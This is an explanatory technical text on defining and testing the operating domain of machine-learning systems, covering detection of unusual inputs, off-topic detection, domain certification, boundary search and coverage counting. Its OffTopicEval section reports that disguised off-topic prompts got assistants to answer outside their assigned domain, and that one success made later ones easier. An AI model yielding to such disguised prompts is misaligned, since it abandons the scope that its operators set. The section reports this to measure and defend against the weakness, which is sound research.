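The Mapillary precision is probably too high for rare conditions, because that dataset mostly contains common things such as roads, buildings and standard signs. Suppose 10 of 10,000 test images show hail, and a recogniser tags all ten correctly but also tags 1% of the other 9,990 images, about 100, as hail. Then about 100 of the 110 hail tags, or 91%, are wrong.

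In general, if p is the share of images that show the condition, r the recogniser's recall and f the rate at which it tags other images by mistake, then

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

If hail appears in 0.1% of inputs and the tagger catches all of it, the false positive rate has to fall to about 0.1% before half of the hail tags are right. At a false positive rate of 1%, counting the tags would overstate the amount of hail in the test set by a factor of eleven. Data collected with equal numbers of every condition, as in the 232-condition set, can't reveal this problem.

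### Scores that need no attributes

Detectors that work without attributes mostly use one of three kinds of score. A *confidence* score comes from the model's own output. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class and turns these into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The simplest detector rejects an input if the largest class probability is below a threshold. But *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) warns that these probabilities may be too high for out-of-distribution inputs. One weakness is that they depend only on the differences between raw scores. Raw scores of 9 for "person" and 4 for "no person" give a 99.3% probability of a person, and so do 3 and −2. The energy score, log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), also depends on the overall level of the raw scores zⱼ, and is about 9 for the first pair and 3 for the second. If familiar pictures usually score around 9, a picture that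 scores 3 is suspicious.

A *distance* score measures how far an input is from the training data, usually in terms of features, the numbers that the model computes on the way to its output. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x holds the input's features, μ is their average in the training data, and the matrix Σ describes how they vary together. Suppose one feature rises with brightness, another rises with sharpness, and their correlation in the training data is 0.9. A picture that is two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. A picture that is equally bright but two standard deviations *below* average in sharpness has a distance of 8.9, although neither value is remarkable by itself. A box like the one Mangal and colleagues use would accept both pictures. The glare monitor of Kapoor and colleagues also uses a distance,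 in its case to the nearest reference picture.

A *density* score estimates how probable an input is, given the training data. For the runway images, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* uses four properties: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. The researchers fitted a curve to the distribution of each property in the training images and rejected any image with a value far out in a tail. They meant to exclude only extreme values, giving 1% as an example. The detector rejected 19% of the ordinary test images, which showed runways missing from the training set.

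All three scores need a threshold, and none of them uses the membership rule. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* describes estimating the expected inputs from the training set as one way to define part of an ODD. This replaces the declared boundary with the boundary of the training data, which is risky when the two differ.

### Unusual inputs and excluded inputs

An input can be unlike the training data, outside the ODD, both or neither:

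| | Like the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the ODD** | Image: a pedestrian on a dry street at noon. Text: "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" | Image: a pedestrian in a carnival costume at noon. Text: the question about ibuprofeno, if all the training messages were in a single language |
| **Outside the ODD** | Image: heavy rain at night, if the developers trained on such pictures anyway. Text: "Can I take warfarin with food?" | Image: heavy rain at night, with headlights reflected in floodwater. Text: a question in Finnish about income tax |

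A detector of unusual inputs will probably accept the excluded question about warfarin, because people write about warfarin and ibuprofen in the same kinds of sentences. It may reject the man in the carnival costume, although the shuttle has to detect him. Excluded inputs that resemble the training data aren't rare. Before the researchers removed them, 36% of the runway training images were outside the ODD.

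The term "out-of-distribution" is confusing because it has more than one sense. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the example of a traffic sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images. The paper calls both signs out-of-distribution, the first relative to the ODD and the second relative to the model. It also describes a sign that the model failed to learn because of how the developers set up its training. If the training data contain plenty of pictures of that sign, an out-of-distribution detector that looks only for unusual images is unlikely to flag it.

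*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes the distribution of sensor data from an ODD described by weather, roads and traffic. If the shuttle's owner replaces the camera, every picture may become unusual even though the ODD has not changed.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs to test whether it would catch a model's mistakes. The detector received a mix of ordinary test pictures, pictures of new kinds of objects, altered pictures and adversarial ones (pictures changed to fool the model), and it rejected all but the ordinary ones.

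In a typical experiment with new kinds of objects, which the model can't classify correctly, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the model's errors, and these were on ordinary pictures. With altered pictures it missed more errors and rejected many pictures that the model had classified correctly. It isn't clear which altered pictures a perfect detector should reject. One model correctly classified 94% of the original pictures, 80% after a mild increase in brightness and 55% after a stronger one, with no obvious point at which the pictures stopped being familiar. Guérin and colleagues therefore propose judging detectors by how many of the model's errors they reject, which means looking for the performance boundary.

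The figures in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* allow such a comparison. The runway detector made an error on 20% of the ordinary test images, so rejecting images at random would also give a set with about 20% errors. Dividing the published rates gives:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Rejected images with an error |
|---|---|---|
| ODD check on position and tilt | 20.5% | 22% |
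| Detector of unusual images | 19.1% | 21% |
| Monitor of the model's internal features | 10.6% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% |

On these images, being outside the ODD or unusual was almost no help in predicting whether the runway detector would fail. The researchers point out that the three monitors together caught about half of all errors, and that their combined gain was nearly the sum of their separate gains. But the table shows they also rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. An ODD check is still useful here because the maker's claims don't cover an aircraft outside the cone, even if the detector works well there.

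The detector of unusual images rejected 95% of images with the strongest artificial fog. The ODD excludes fog, but the check on position and tilt couldn't detect it, so the unusual-image detector made up for the lack of a fog recogniser. It also rejected every image with moderate blur, including the 58% on which the runway detector was still right.

### How often an alarm is right

A detector with good error rates can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of inputs are outside the domain, and a detector catches 95% of those and gives a false alarm on 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 inputs:

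- 100 are outside, and the detector catches 95 of them
- 9,900 are inside, and the detector rejects 495 of them
- 95 of the 590 alarms are right, which is about 16%.

In a benchmark with equal numbers of inputs inside and outside the domain, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Only 5 of the 9,410 accepted inputs are outside the domain, so acceptances are much more reliable than alarms. But if the shuttle ran the check once a minute for twelve hours, false alarms would stop it about 36 times a day, and its operator might well turn the check off.

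### Off-topic questions

Developers of text assistants worked on this problem before large language models became common. Their systems sorted each message into one of a fixed list of intents, such as transferring money or telling a joke, and gave a wrong answer whenever a message fitted none of them. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, a dataset for testing whether a system recognises such messages. It has 22,500 queries for 150 intents and 1,200 out-of-scope queries in the same style, such as one asking how the user's sports teams are doing.

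"An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction" tested three methods: adding "out of scope" as a 151st intent, rejecting queries with low confidence, and using a separate classifier to filter queries before assigning intents. BERT, a leading language model at the time, chose the right intent for about 96% of in-scope queries, but with a confidence threshold it recognised only 52% of out-of-scope ones. The best result from any system was 66%, which required 250 out-of-scope training examples.

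Such examples are hard to collect. When Larson and colleagues asked people to write queries on topics outside the list, only about 69% of the queries were out of scope. Those detection rates are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the dataset, for instance in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026).

Developers now often write the domain into a language model's instructions and let the model decide whether an input lies inside it. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works with 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one for medical appointments. Each assistant's instructions describe its role, what it may and may not answer, how to resist manipulation and what to say when it refuses.

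Each assistant received 50 questions inside its domain, which ChatGPT-5 wrote and three people checked, and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. Another language model then rewrote the exam questions to look as if they belonged to the assistant's domain. The researchers also ran the tests in Chinese and Hindi. Their score is the harmonic mean of A, the share of in-domain questions accepted, and R, the average refusal rate for plain and disguised off-topic questions:

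score = 2 × A × R / (A + R).

For GPT-5 in English, A is 99.05 and R is (98.38 + 63.35) / 2 = 80.87, which gives 89.0. Some of the English results, in per cent:

| Model | In-domain accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
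| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how well current models do. Even then, the best of them almost always recognised a disguised exam question. But Lei and colleagues found another disguise, which they keep private, that got ChatGPT-5 and a Claude model to answer a programming question outside the domain.

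A successful attack can make the next one easier. An HR assistant based on Llama-3.3 refused 69% of disguised questions, but only 3% once it had already answered another one. A system can therefore accept or refuse the same message depending on what came before it, even if the rule hasn't changed.

Adding a reminder after the user's message helped some models a lot. When the researchers told Llama-3.3 to forget the text above and focus on its original instructions, its score rose from 54 to 95, and it still accepted 98% of in-domain questions. With the same reminder, the share of in-domain questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted fell from 97% to 57%, so the owner of an assistant would have to test the reminder on each model.

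The benchmark mostly measures how models handle disguised questions whose actual topics are clearly outside the domain. The medicines assistant's difficult cases are closer to the boundary, so a model could refuse every algebra exam question and still recommend ibuprofen to someone taking warfarin.

### Limiting the answers instead

Some owners may care less about what people ask than about what the system answers. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of any given off-topic answer, whatever the user types. This doesn't require classifying the question.

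Their method, VALID, needs two language models. A capable model L writes an answer y to the prompt x. A small guide model G, trained only on text from the domain, then computes how probable that answer is without seeing the prompt. If N is the length of the answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), the system accepts it only when

log₂(L(y given x) / G(y)) ≤ k × N,

where the owner chooses k. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in all, and then the system declines to answer.

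The guarantee follows in a few steps. If the system accepts y, the test says that L's probability of writing y is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). The probability of producing and accepting y in one try can't be higher than that, and T tries can multiply it by at most T. So, for every prompt,

probability of answering y ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The right-hand side doesn't contain the prompt, so no clever wording can raise the limit for a given answer.

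Suppose an answer has ten tokens, k = 2, T = 1, and L gives every token a probability of 0.1. If the guide gives each token of a medical answer a probability of 0.05, the logarithm of the ratio is 10, which is below the limit of 20, so the system accepts the answer. If the guide gives each token of an answer about tax fraud only 0.01, the logarithm is 33, so the system rejects it. For any prompt, the probability that the system returns that tax answer is at most 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

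In a test on medical questions, Emde and colleagues set the limit at 10⁻⁵ for every answer in a non-medical collection. The system then rejected 15% of the correct medical answers in a test set, and its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the benchmark score fell to 47.7%.

The mathematics holds for any prompt, but its practical value depends on some assumptions:

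- *The guide gives off-topic answers a low probability.* The guide is small and may not distinguish sentences with opposite meanings. VALID could keep an assistant on the subject of medicines without making its advice correct.
- *The collection of off-topic answers is typical.* Nobody can list every off-topic answer, so the researchers check the limit on a finite sample.
- *A limit on each answer is enough.* For 1,000 off-topic answers, the guarantee limits the total probability only to 1,000 times the individual limit. At ten requests a second and a limit of 10⁻⁹, any one of these answers should appear less than once a year, but the guarantee would allow about 315 appearances for all of them together.
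- *An answer makes sense without its question.* The researchers give the example of "Once a year", which is a good answer from a tax assistant about tax returns and a bad one about showers. "Take one tablet a day" may be right for loratadine and dangerous for warfarin, but the guide gives it the same probability in both cases.

The last assumption is the most serious for the medicines assistant. Training L to repeat the name of the medicine in every answer would help, because the name would then be available to the guide.

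### Reducing the errors, and what it costs

People can check the rare tags. At five seconds per image, looking through the 110 images tagged "hail" and removing the 100 wrong ones takes about nine minutes. This doesn't recover images that the recogniser missed. With a recall of 0.73, about three of the ten hail images would still be among almost 9,900 untagged images, and looking through those would take nearly 14 hours.

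If testers need only the number of hail pictures, they can correct the count with the recogniser's known error rates:

true share ≈ (tagged share − f) / (r − f).

In the example, this is (1.1% − 1%) / (100% − 1%), or about 0.1%, which is right. But measuring f as 0.9% instead of 1% doubles the answer to 0.2%, so the correction needs a large, carefully labelled sample to measure f. It also doesn't show which pictures contain hail.

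A second detector can confirm alarms. If it has the same error rates as the one that catches 95% of excluded inputs, and its errors are independent, both detectors flag about 90 of the 100 excluded inputs and 25 of the others. The share of correct alarms rises from 16% to 78%, but the number of missed inputs doubles from five to ten. Independence is hard to achieve when two programs process the same image with glare. A rain sensor and a camera are more likely to fail at different times.

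The engineer can set two thresholds instead of one and treat borderline inputs, which fall between them, as undecided. The medicines assistant can handle these fairly easily by asking which product the user means, although users will give up if it asks too often. The shuttle has to slow down, stop or call a remote operator, who needs to be available. If 5% of 10,000 inputs are undecided, the system or a person has to handle those 500 inputs.

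The membership rule can make some undecided readings irrelevant. The shuttle's rule excludes heavy rain only at night, so the shuttle can keep driving at noon even if its rain reading is undecided. A detector that gives a single score for the whole picture can't be combined with such a rule in this way, because the score doesn't show whether the rain or something else made the picture unusual.

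## Finding the boundary from data and from failures

Sometimes nobody can write the membership rule in advance. An engineer may know the range of each attribute but not which values occur together, or may have inherited a system with years of recordings and no specification. The engineer then has to find the boundary from recordings, which show the conditions the developers have data for, and from test results, which show where the system stops meeting its requirement.

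### Boxes and hulls

The simplest boundary is a box, with a minimum and a maximum for each attribute. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) uses a box for a program that reads 14 flight parameters at 25 successive moments. An input is inside the domain if all 350 numbers are within their limits. Those limits come from the helicopter's flight envelope, but an engineer can also set limits from the smallest and largest values in any set of recordings.

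Such a box, like the one Mangal and colleagues drew around their embeddings, can contain combinations that nobody recorded. If the shuttle's recordings come from dry winter mornings as cold as −12 °C and summer afternoons at 20 °C with 12 mm of rain an hour, the box around them also contains that much rain at −12 °C.

A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every sample, is tighter and leaves out that corner. But it also contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. A quarter of the way from the coldest morning to the rainy afternoon, the line passes through −4 °C and 3 mm an hour. This is freezing rain, which can cover a lens with ice, and the developers have no pictures of it.

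### A domain built from kernels

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, avoid this by building the domain outwards from each sample. Every sample xᵢ gets a kernel, a bell-shaped function that is 1 at the sample and falls towards 0 with distance. With one attribute and a kernel of width w, the local affinity of a point x is

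αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / (2w²)).

The overall affinity combines these:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

A point is inside the domain if its overall affinity reaches a threshold. Take two samples, at 0 and 3, with width 1 and a threshold of 0.5:

| Point | Affinity to the sample at 0 | Affinity to the sample at 3 | Overall affinity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 1 − 0.675 × 0.675 = 0.54 | inside |
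| 4.5 | below 0.001 | 0.325 | 0.32 | outside |

Both points are 1.5 away from the nearest sample, but the first has a sample on either side. Unlike a hull, the domain extends a little beyond the data, from about −1.2 to 4.2. If the second sample were at 4 instead of 3, the midpoint would score only 0.25 and the domain would split in two.

Christensen and colleagues calculate the widths from the data. They start with the median distance between a sample and its nearest neighbour. With 1,000 samples, the widest kernels are about 2.6 times this median, and isolated samples get much narrower ones. A single recording of hail therefore adds less to the domain than a recording with many similar ones nearby.

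They also calibrate the threshold by scoring recordings they did not use to build the kernels, much as Kapoor and colleagues set theirs for glare. With 99 such recordings from inside the domain and a limit of 10% on wrong exclusions, the threshold is the tenth lowest score. This does not limit how many points from outside the domain are wrongly included.

Known outside points need a separate procedure, which comes before the threshold:

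1. Find the outside point with the highest affinity.
2. If its affinity is no higher than an agreed maximum, stop.
3. Otherwise, narrow the kernel that contributes most to it, and go back to step 1.

Suppose the engineers learn that 1.5 is outside the domain, set the maximum score there at 0.1 and halve one kernel's squared width in each round. After four rounds, both kernels have a width of 0.5, and the point 1.5 scores 0.02. With the threshold still at 0.5, the domain is now two short intervals, around 0 and around 3. The point 4 has also dropped out, although there was no evidence that it was outside. In tests by Christensen and colleagues, at most 5% of the valid points that had been inside were lost this way.

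### How well the kernels did

The first tests used artificial domains with known boundaries and 1,000 samples. Christensen and colleagues compared their method with *one-class* methods, which learn a region from examples of its inside only. In the table, 1 means that a method ranks every inside point above every outside point:

| Method | Ring | Two discs | Banana shape | Five attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
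| Kernel-based domain | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| Mixture of bell-shaped clusters | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.854 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
| Convex hull | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

The mixture of clusters outperformed the kernel-based domain in every column, and a simple distance to the nearest neighbours did about as well. Christensen and colleagues argue that their method suits certification because it gives the same domain whatever the order of the data. They also prove that the procedure for outside points always ends, but they don't claim greater accuracy.

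The threshold needs calibrating, as the domain with five attributes shows. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the kernel-based domain accepted 86% of the points outside the true domain. Many wide kernels overlapped, so even distant points scored close to 1.

The aviation tests used recorded states from two simplified collision-avoidance systems, 622,110 for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. With a 10% limit on wrong exclusions, more than 99% of the points the method accepted belonged to the known domains. But it accepted only 59% of the vertical domain's test points and 46% of the horizontal domain's, because the recordings contain no states from large parts of either domain. Both known domains are also boxes, which a table of ranges describes exactly, so these results don't show how well the method handles a complicated boundary.

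In a more informative test, Christensen and colleagues removed the part of the vertical data in which another aircraft was within 300 feet vertically and at most eight seconds from its closest approach. The convex hull accepted 55% of the test points in this gap, and the kernels accepted 4.2%. Using the removed records as known outside points lowered the kernels' acceptance rate to 0.55%.

The aviation experiments took 11 to 14 hours each on a powerful desktop computer. Much of that time may be avoidable, because 5,000 randomly chosen vertical samples gave almost the same domain as all 622,110.

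The method needs lists of numbers, so the shuttle would have to get them from instruments or a recogniser. Distances between those numbers can also mislead. For example, the horizontal system's kernels treat bearings of 179° and −179° as far apart, although they differ by two degrees. More fundamentally, the kernels show where data are dense, and Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conditions in the recordings stay inside the domain. Test results are needed to find those conditions.

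### Pairs on either side of a failure

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, search for pairs of similar inputs of which the system handles one and fails on the other. The performance boundary runs between the two. Their tool, DeepJanus, changes a description of the input rather than its pixels, such as the curves that form a handwritten digit or the points that shape a road. It works as follows:

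1. Take an input that the system handles correctly, copy it, and change one copy slightly.
2. Run the system on both and score each result, with positive numbers for success and negative ones for failure. For a car, the score is the smallest distance between its centre and the edge of its lane.
3. Favour pairs whose scores have a small product, which means they are near the boundary. Also favour pairs whose members are alike and which differ from the pairs already stored.
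4. When one member passes and the other fails, store the pair. If a very similar pair is already in store, keep whichever has the closer members.
5. Change the surviving pairs again, replace some of the weakest with new ones, and return to step 2.

Each run on digits took 4,000 rounds with 100 pairs. Every road test requires a simulated drive, so the road runs had only 100 rounds with 12 pairs.

Riccio and Tonella tried DeepJanus on a good and a poor version of each of two systems. One system was a digit classifier, whose two versions had accuracies of 99.1% and 84.3%. They showed people 90 misclassified boundary images from each version. People read 82 of the poor classifier's images and 69 of the good one's as the intended digit. So even the good classifier's boundary runs mostly through legible digits.

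The lane-keeping results were clearer. Riccio and Tonella counted a road as valid if its bends were no tighter than an American design guideline allows. Only one of the 142 roads on which the good system failed was valid, compared with 56 of 229 for the poor system. An engineer could reasonably ignore the good system's other 141 failures, because they lie outside any domain worth declaring.

Simulators don't always give the same result twice, which can create false pairs. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) applies the idea to nearby driving states. When it finds a pair, it reruns each state three times. At the end, it reruns every stored pair ten times and reports how often the pair still holds. The search takes up to 400 simulations, not counting the reruns.

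*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) builds on a newer tool, Mimicry, which alters the internal representations of an image generator to find pictures on which a classifier gives similar confidence to different classes. Similar confidence is the right response to a scrawl halfway between a 5 and a 6, so a person still has to look at the pictures to judge whether the classifier has failed.

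### Choosing the next test

If one attribute decides the outcome and repeating a test always gives the same result, repeated halving finds the boundary quickly. For example, if the narrowest passable corridor is between 2 and 4 metres wide, seven runs can locate that width to within 2 cm. But with five attributes, a grid with ten values per attribute needs 100,000 runs.

Adaptive sampling spends those runs where the outcome is in doubt. In *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* (2021), a fast statistical model learns from an initial set of simulations and predicts the probability P that an untested scenario violates the requirement. The method then favours scenarios with a high value of

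a = 1 − 2 × |P − 0.5|.

The value of a is 1 when P is 0.5, and only 0.2 when P is 0.9. After running the chosen scenarios, the engineers retrain the statistical model and choose again. This method can miss failures where the model's predictions are confident but wrong. If the model predicts a 1% chance of failure in a region nobody has tested, a is 0.02 there, and the method will rarely choose scenarios from that region.

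Calculating the boundary also takes computing time. *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2019) estimates the boundary with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of samples, so twice as many samples take eight times as long. *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis* (2022) reduces the number of slow, detailed simulations by spreading faster ones widely and concentrating the detailed ones near the boundary between outcomes.

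Two works refine the approach, though neither is about perception. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) moves along the estimated boundary and spreads the samples out, because sampling by uncertainty alone tends to keep testing the same stretch. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) compares boundary sampling with random sampling on a problem from control theory. The two methods needed about the same number of samples, but boundary sampling tended to produce fewer errors of both kinds. This gain in accuracy is more modest than the halving example suggests.

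### Boundaries in noisy simulations

In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) measured boundaries for seven driving programs in the CARLA simulator. In one series, two parked cars leave a corridor that narrows from 3.64 metres to nothing over 12 steps. Each program drove every width three times. The researchers count a corridor as passable if it is at least 2.30 metres wide, which allows for the car's width, its mirrors and a margin.

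They estimate two probabilities at each width: that the program attempts the passage and that it gets through without contact. They fit a curve to each probability, and the boundary is the width at which the curve crosses one half. For a program called TFv6, the two boundaries are at 2.82 and 2.84 metres, so it mostly attempts passages it can get through. SimLingo attempts every width, even the closed corridor, but its boundary for getting through without contact is at 3.38 metres.

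A single score can hide this difference. CARLA's usual driving score rewards progress along the route, so SimLingo scored higher on the blocked corridors by driving into the parked cars (an average of 52.2) than the programs that always stopped there (averages between 37.8 and 40.6).

The simulator adds noise. Five runs with the same width and settings led to two different outcomes, with scores of 53.7 and 32.2. Bulat and colleagues therefore report intervals, and TFv6's boundary for a clean passage could be anywhere from 2.59 to 3.14 metres. That boundary is the width at which half of all passages are clean. A town would want a far higher share, which means a wider corridor, and three runs per width are too few to find the width at which 99% are clean.

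A boundary found in one scene may not hold in another. When street barriers and a vending machine formed the corridor, SimLingo passed cleanly down to 2.44 metres, the narrowest of any program. In a series with clutter beside the road, TFv6 would not pass even when nothing stuck out into its lane, yet it passed every time when the clutter stuck out furthest, so no single limit describes its behaviour. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found similar irregularity in the driving system Apollo, which in one scenario failed at distances of more than 150 metres.

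### Weak subgroups

Corridor width is easy to vary, but some failures occur on inputs that combine several ordinary features. A detector may do well at dusk and on people in dark coats, but badly on people in dark coats at dusk. If only one picture in a thousand shows that combination, a test set of 10,000 has about ten examples, too few to change the average score much.

In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) generate the missing pictures with a text-to-image model. Their method, PromptAttack, starts from a domain declared as lists of attribute values. It selects combinations of these values, turns each into a caption and generates many pictures from it. The classifier under test labels the pictures, and the method ranks the combinations by the median score for the correct class. The combinations with the lowest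 medians are those on which the classifier may fail systematically.

In one example, three classifiers usually recognised minivans, but each often mislabelled a particular type of minivan picture, as a snowplough, a pickup or a police van. The example used 400 pictures for each combination, and at that rate the shuttle's 96 combinations would need 38,400. PromptAttack can reduce the number of pictures by choosing fewer combinations that still include every pair of values, or every set of three.

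The generator may also cause a low score, as it did for the green-light requirement of Mozumder and colleagues. The median prevents a few bad pictures from deciding the result, but it doesn't help if the generator gets a combination wrong most of the time. Metzen and colleagues also assume that every picture clearly belongs to one class, which is doubtful for the shuttle's partly hidden pedestrians. The testers should look at the worst group's pictures before retraining anything.

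*EvalTree* (2025) looks for groups of existing test questions on which a language model does poorly, without anyone having to list attributes first. A language model describes the ability that each question tests, and another program turns each description into a list of numbers. The method groups similar descriptions, then divides each group into smaller ones to form a tree. A language model summarizes each group, and the method calculates how well the model under test did on it.

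For the medicines assistant, a tree built from 1,000 test questions might have a branch for combining products, with a smaller branch below it for painkillers taken with alcohol. Writing the descriptions would take 1,000 calls to a language model, plus one for each group. If the assistant does well on combinations in general but badly on the smaller branch, its owner knows which questions to work on.

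Small branches can look weak by chance. If the assistant answers 90% of every kind of question correctly, the chance that it gets six or fewer right out of ten is about 1.3%. Among 200 branches of ten questions each, two or three would therefore look seriously weak although nothing is wrong. The owner should write new questions for a suspect branch before acting on it. The tree also can't contain a branch for abilities that no question tests, so it won't show a weakness on children's doses if nobody asked about them. PromptAttack can test conditions missing from the data, but only those in the declared domain.

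### When the boundaries disagree

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) sets two separate requirements for an input: it must be inside the ODD, and it must resemble the training distribution. If an input is inside the ODD but doesn't resemble the training distribution, developers need more data. In a railway example from *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts allow pictures of a part rotated by up to 30° either way. If the training pictures stopped at 20°, developers would have to collect more to find out whether the model works at 25°.

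Test results add the performance boundary, and each combination calls for a different response:

| Declared domain | Test data | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Enough | Meets the requirement | Keep the declaration |
| Inside | Enough | Fails | Improve the model or sensors, and narrow the declaration meanwhile |
| Inside | Little or none | Unknown | Collect data, or narrow the declaration if nobody can |
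| Outside | Enough | Meets the requirement | Widen the declaration if the owner needs it, after a fresh test |
| Outside | Enough | Fails | Keep the exclusion |
| Outside | Little or none | Unknown | Keep the exclusion |

For TFv6, corridors between 2.30 and 2.84 metres wide belong in the second row. They count as passable, but TFv6 gets through cleanly less than half the time. Its owner could exclude narrow corridors from the domain or improve the program.

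Narrowing the declaration works only for conditions that the operator can recognise and avoid. The operator can keep the shuttle in its depot during heavy rain, but can't control what pedestrians wear or whether one steps out from behind a van. If the detector fails on partly hidden people, excluding them from the domain would leave them in just as much danger, so the owner would need a better detector or a slower shuttle.

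More data don't always help either. In another series by Bulat and colleagues, a vending machine stuck out into the lane but left enough room to pass. TFv6 and BridgeDrive hit it in all 36 runs, and so did the rule-based driver whose demonstrations they were trained on. More demonstrations from that driver would teach the same mistake. Improving a model in one situation can also move its boundary in another. When the researchers fine-tuned a warehouse robot's navigation program, the two new versions got through more gaps cleanly but no longer stopped at blocked ones.

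### Drawing the domain around past successes

If engineers test a system, draw its domain around the conditions in which it succeeded and then report that it succeeds inside that domain, their argument is circular. It can also overstate the system's performance. Suppose the shuttle's detector finds 90% of pedestrians in every one of the 96 combinations, and the engineers test each combination with ten pictures. By luck, some combinations will score ten out of ten and others seven. If the engineers keep only those that score at least nine, about 71 combinations will remain, with an average score of 95%, even though the detector still finds only 90% of pedestrians in them.

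Engineers may use past results to propose a domain, but they have to fix it in writing before testing it on new data. Testing ten new pictures for each of the 71 combinations would give a result close to 90% and expose the error. Christensen and colleagues do part of this, setting their threshold with recordings they had not used to build the kernels. But those recordings come from the same source as the rest, and the check tests whether recordings fall inside the domain, not whether the system works there. They therefore describe the domain as one piece of evidence within a broader safety case.

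Test data are no longer fresh once engineers use the results to change the boundary. If the shuttle's engineers drop the combinations that did badly in the second test, they need a third set of pictures to test the new boundary.

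## Counting which combinations of conditions have been tested

Suppose the shuttle's engineers have defined their domain in writing and taken a fresh set of test pictures. They still need to check whether the pictures cover every declared condition. They can look for single values (heavy rain), pairs of values (heavy rain at dusk) or full combinations of all five attributes.

One formula works for all of these. A *t-way combination* gives values to t of the attributes and leaves the others open, so "dusk and heavy rain" is a 2-way combination. The t-way coverage of a test set is

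t-way coverage = (allowed t-way combinations that appear in the set) / (all allowed t-way combinations).

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, write this coverage as |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|, where Dᵗ is the set of t-way combinations that appear in the data and Uᵗ is the set of all valid ones. The ratio measures coverage of single values when t = 1 and of full combinations when t equals the number of attributes. A pair or triple is valid if at least one full combination inside the domain contains it.

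The shuttle's attributes have 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 13 values. To count the pairs, take two attributes at a time:

- light, rain and distance have three values each, which gives 3 × 9 = 27 pairs among them
- each of those three with occlusion or contrast gives 6 × 6 = 36 pairs
- occlusion with contrast gives 4 pairs.

There are 67 pairs of condition values. The rule against heavy rain at night removes one pair, leaving 66, and cuts the number of full combinations from 108 to 96.

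### Ten pictures that cover every pair

A picture of one pedestrian contains ten pairs, because there are ten ways to pick two attributes out of five. A small test set can therefore cover a lot of pairs. This one covers all 66:

| | Light | Rain | Distance | Occlusion | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | none | near | none | low |
| 2 | day | light | far | partial | high |
| 3 | day | heavy | near | none | high |
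| 4 | day | heavy | middle | partial | high |
| 5 | dusk | none | middle | none | high |
| 6 | dusk | light | near | none | low |
| 7 | dusk | heavy | far | partial | low |
| 8 | night | none | near | partial | high |
| 9 | night | none | far | none | low |
| 10 | night | light | middle | partial | low |

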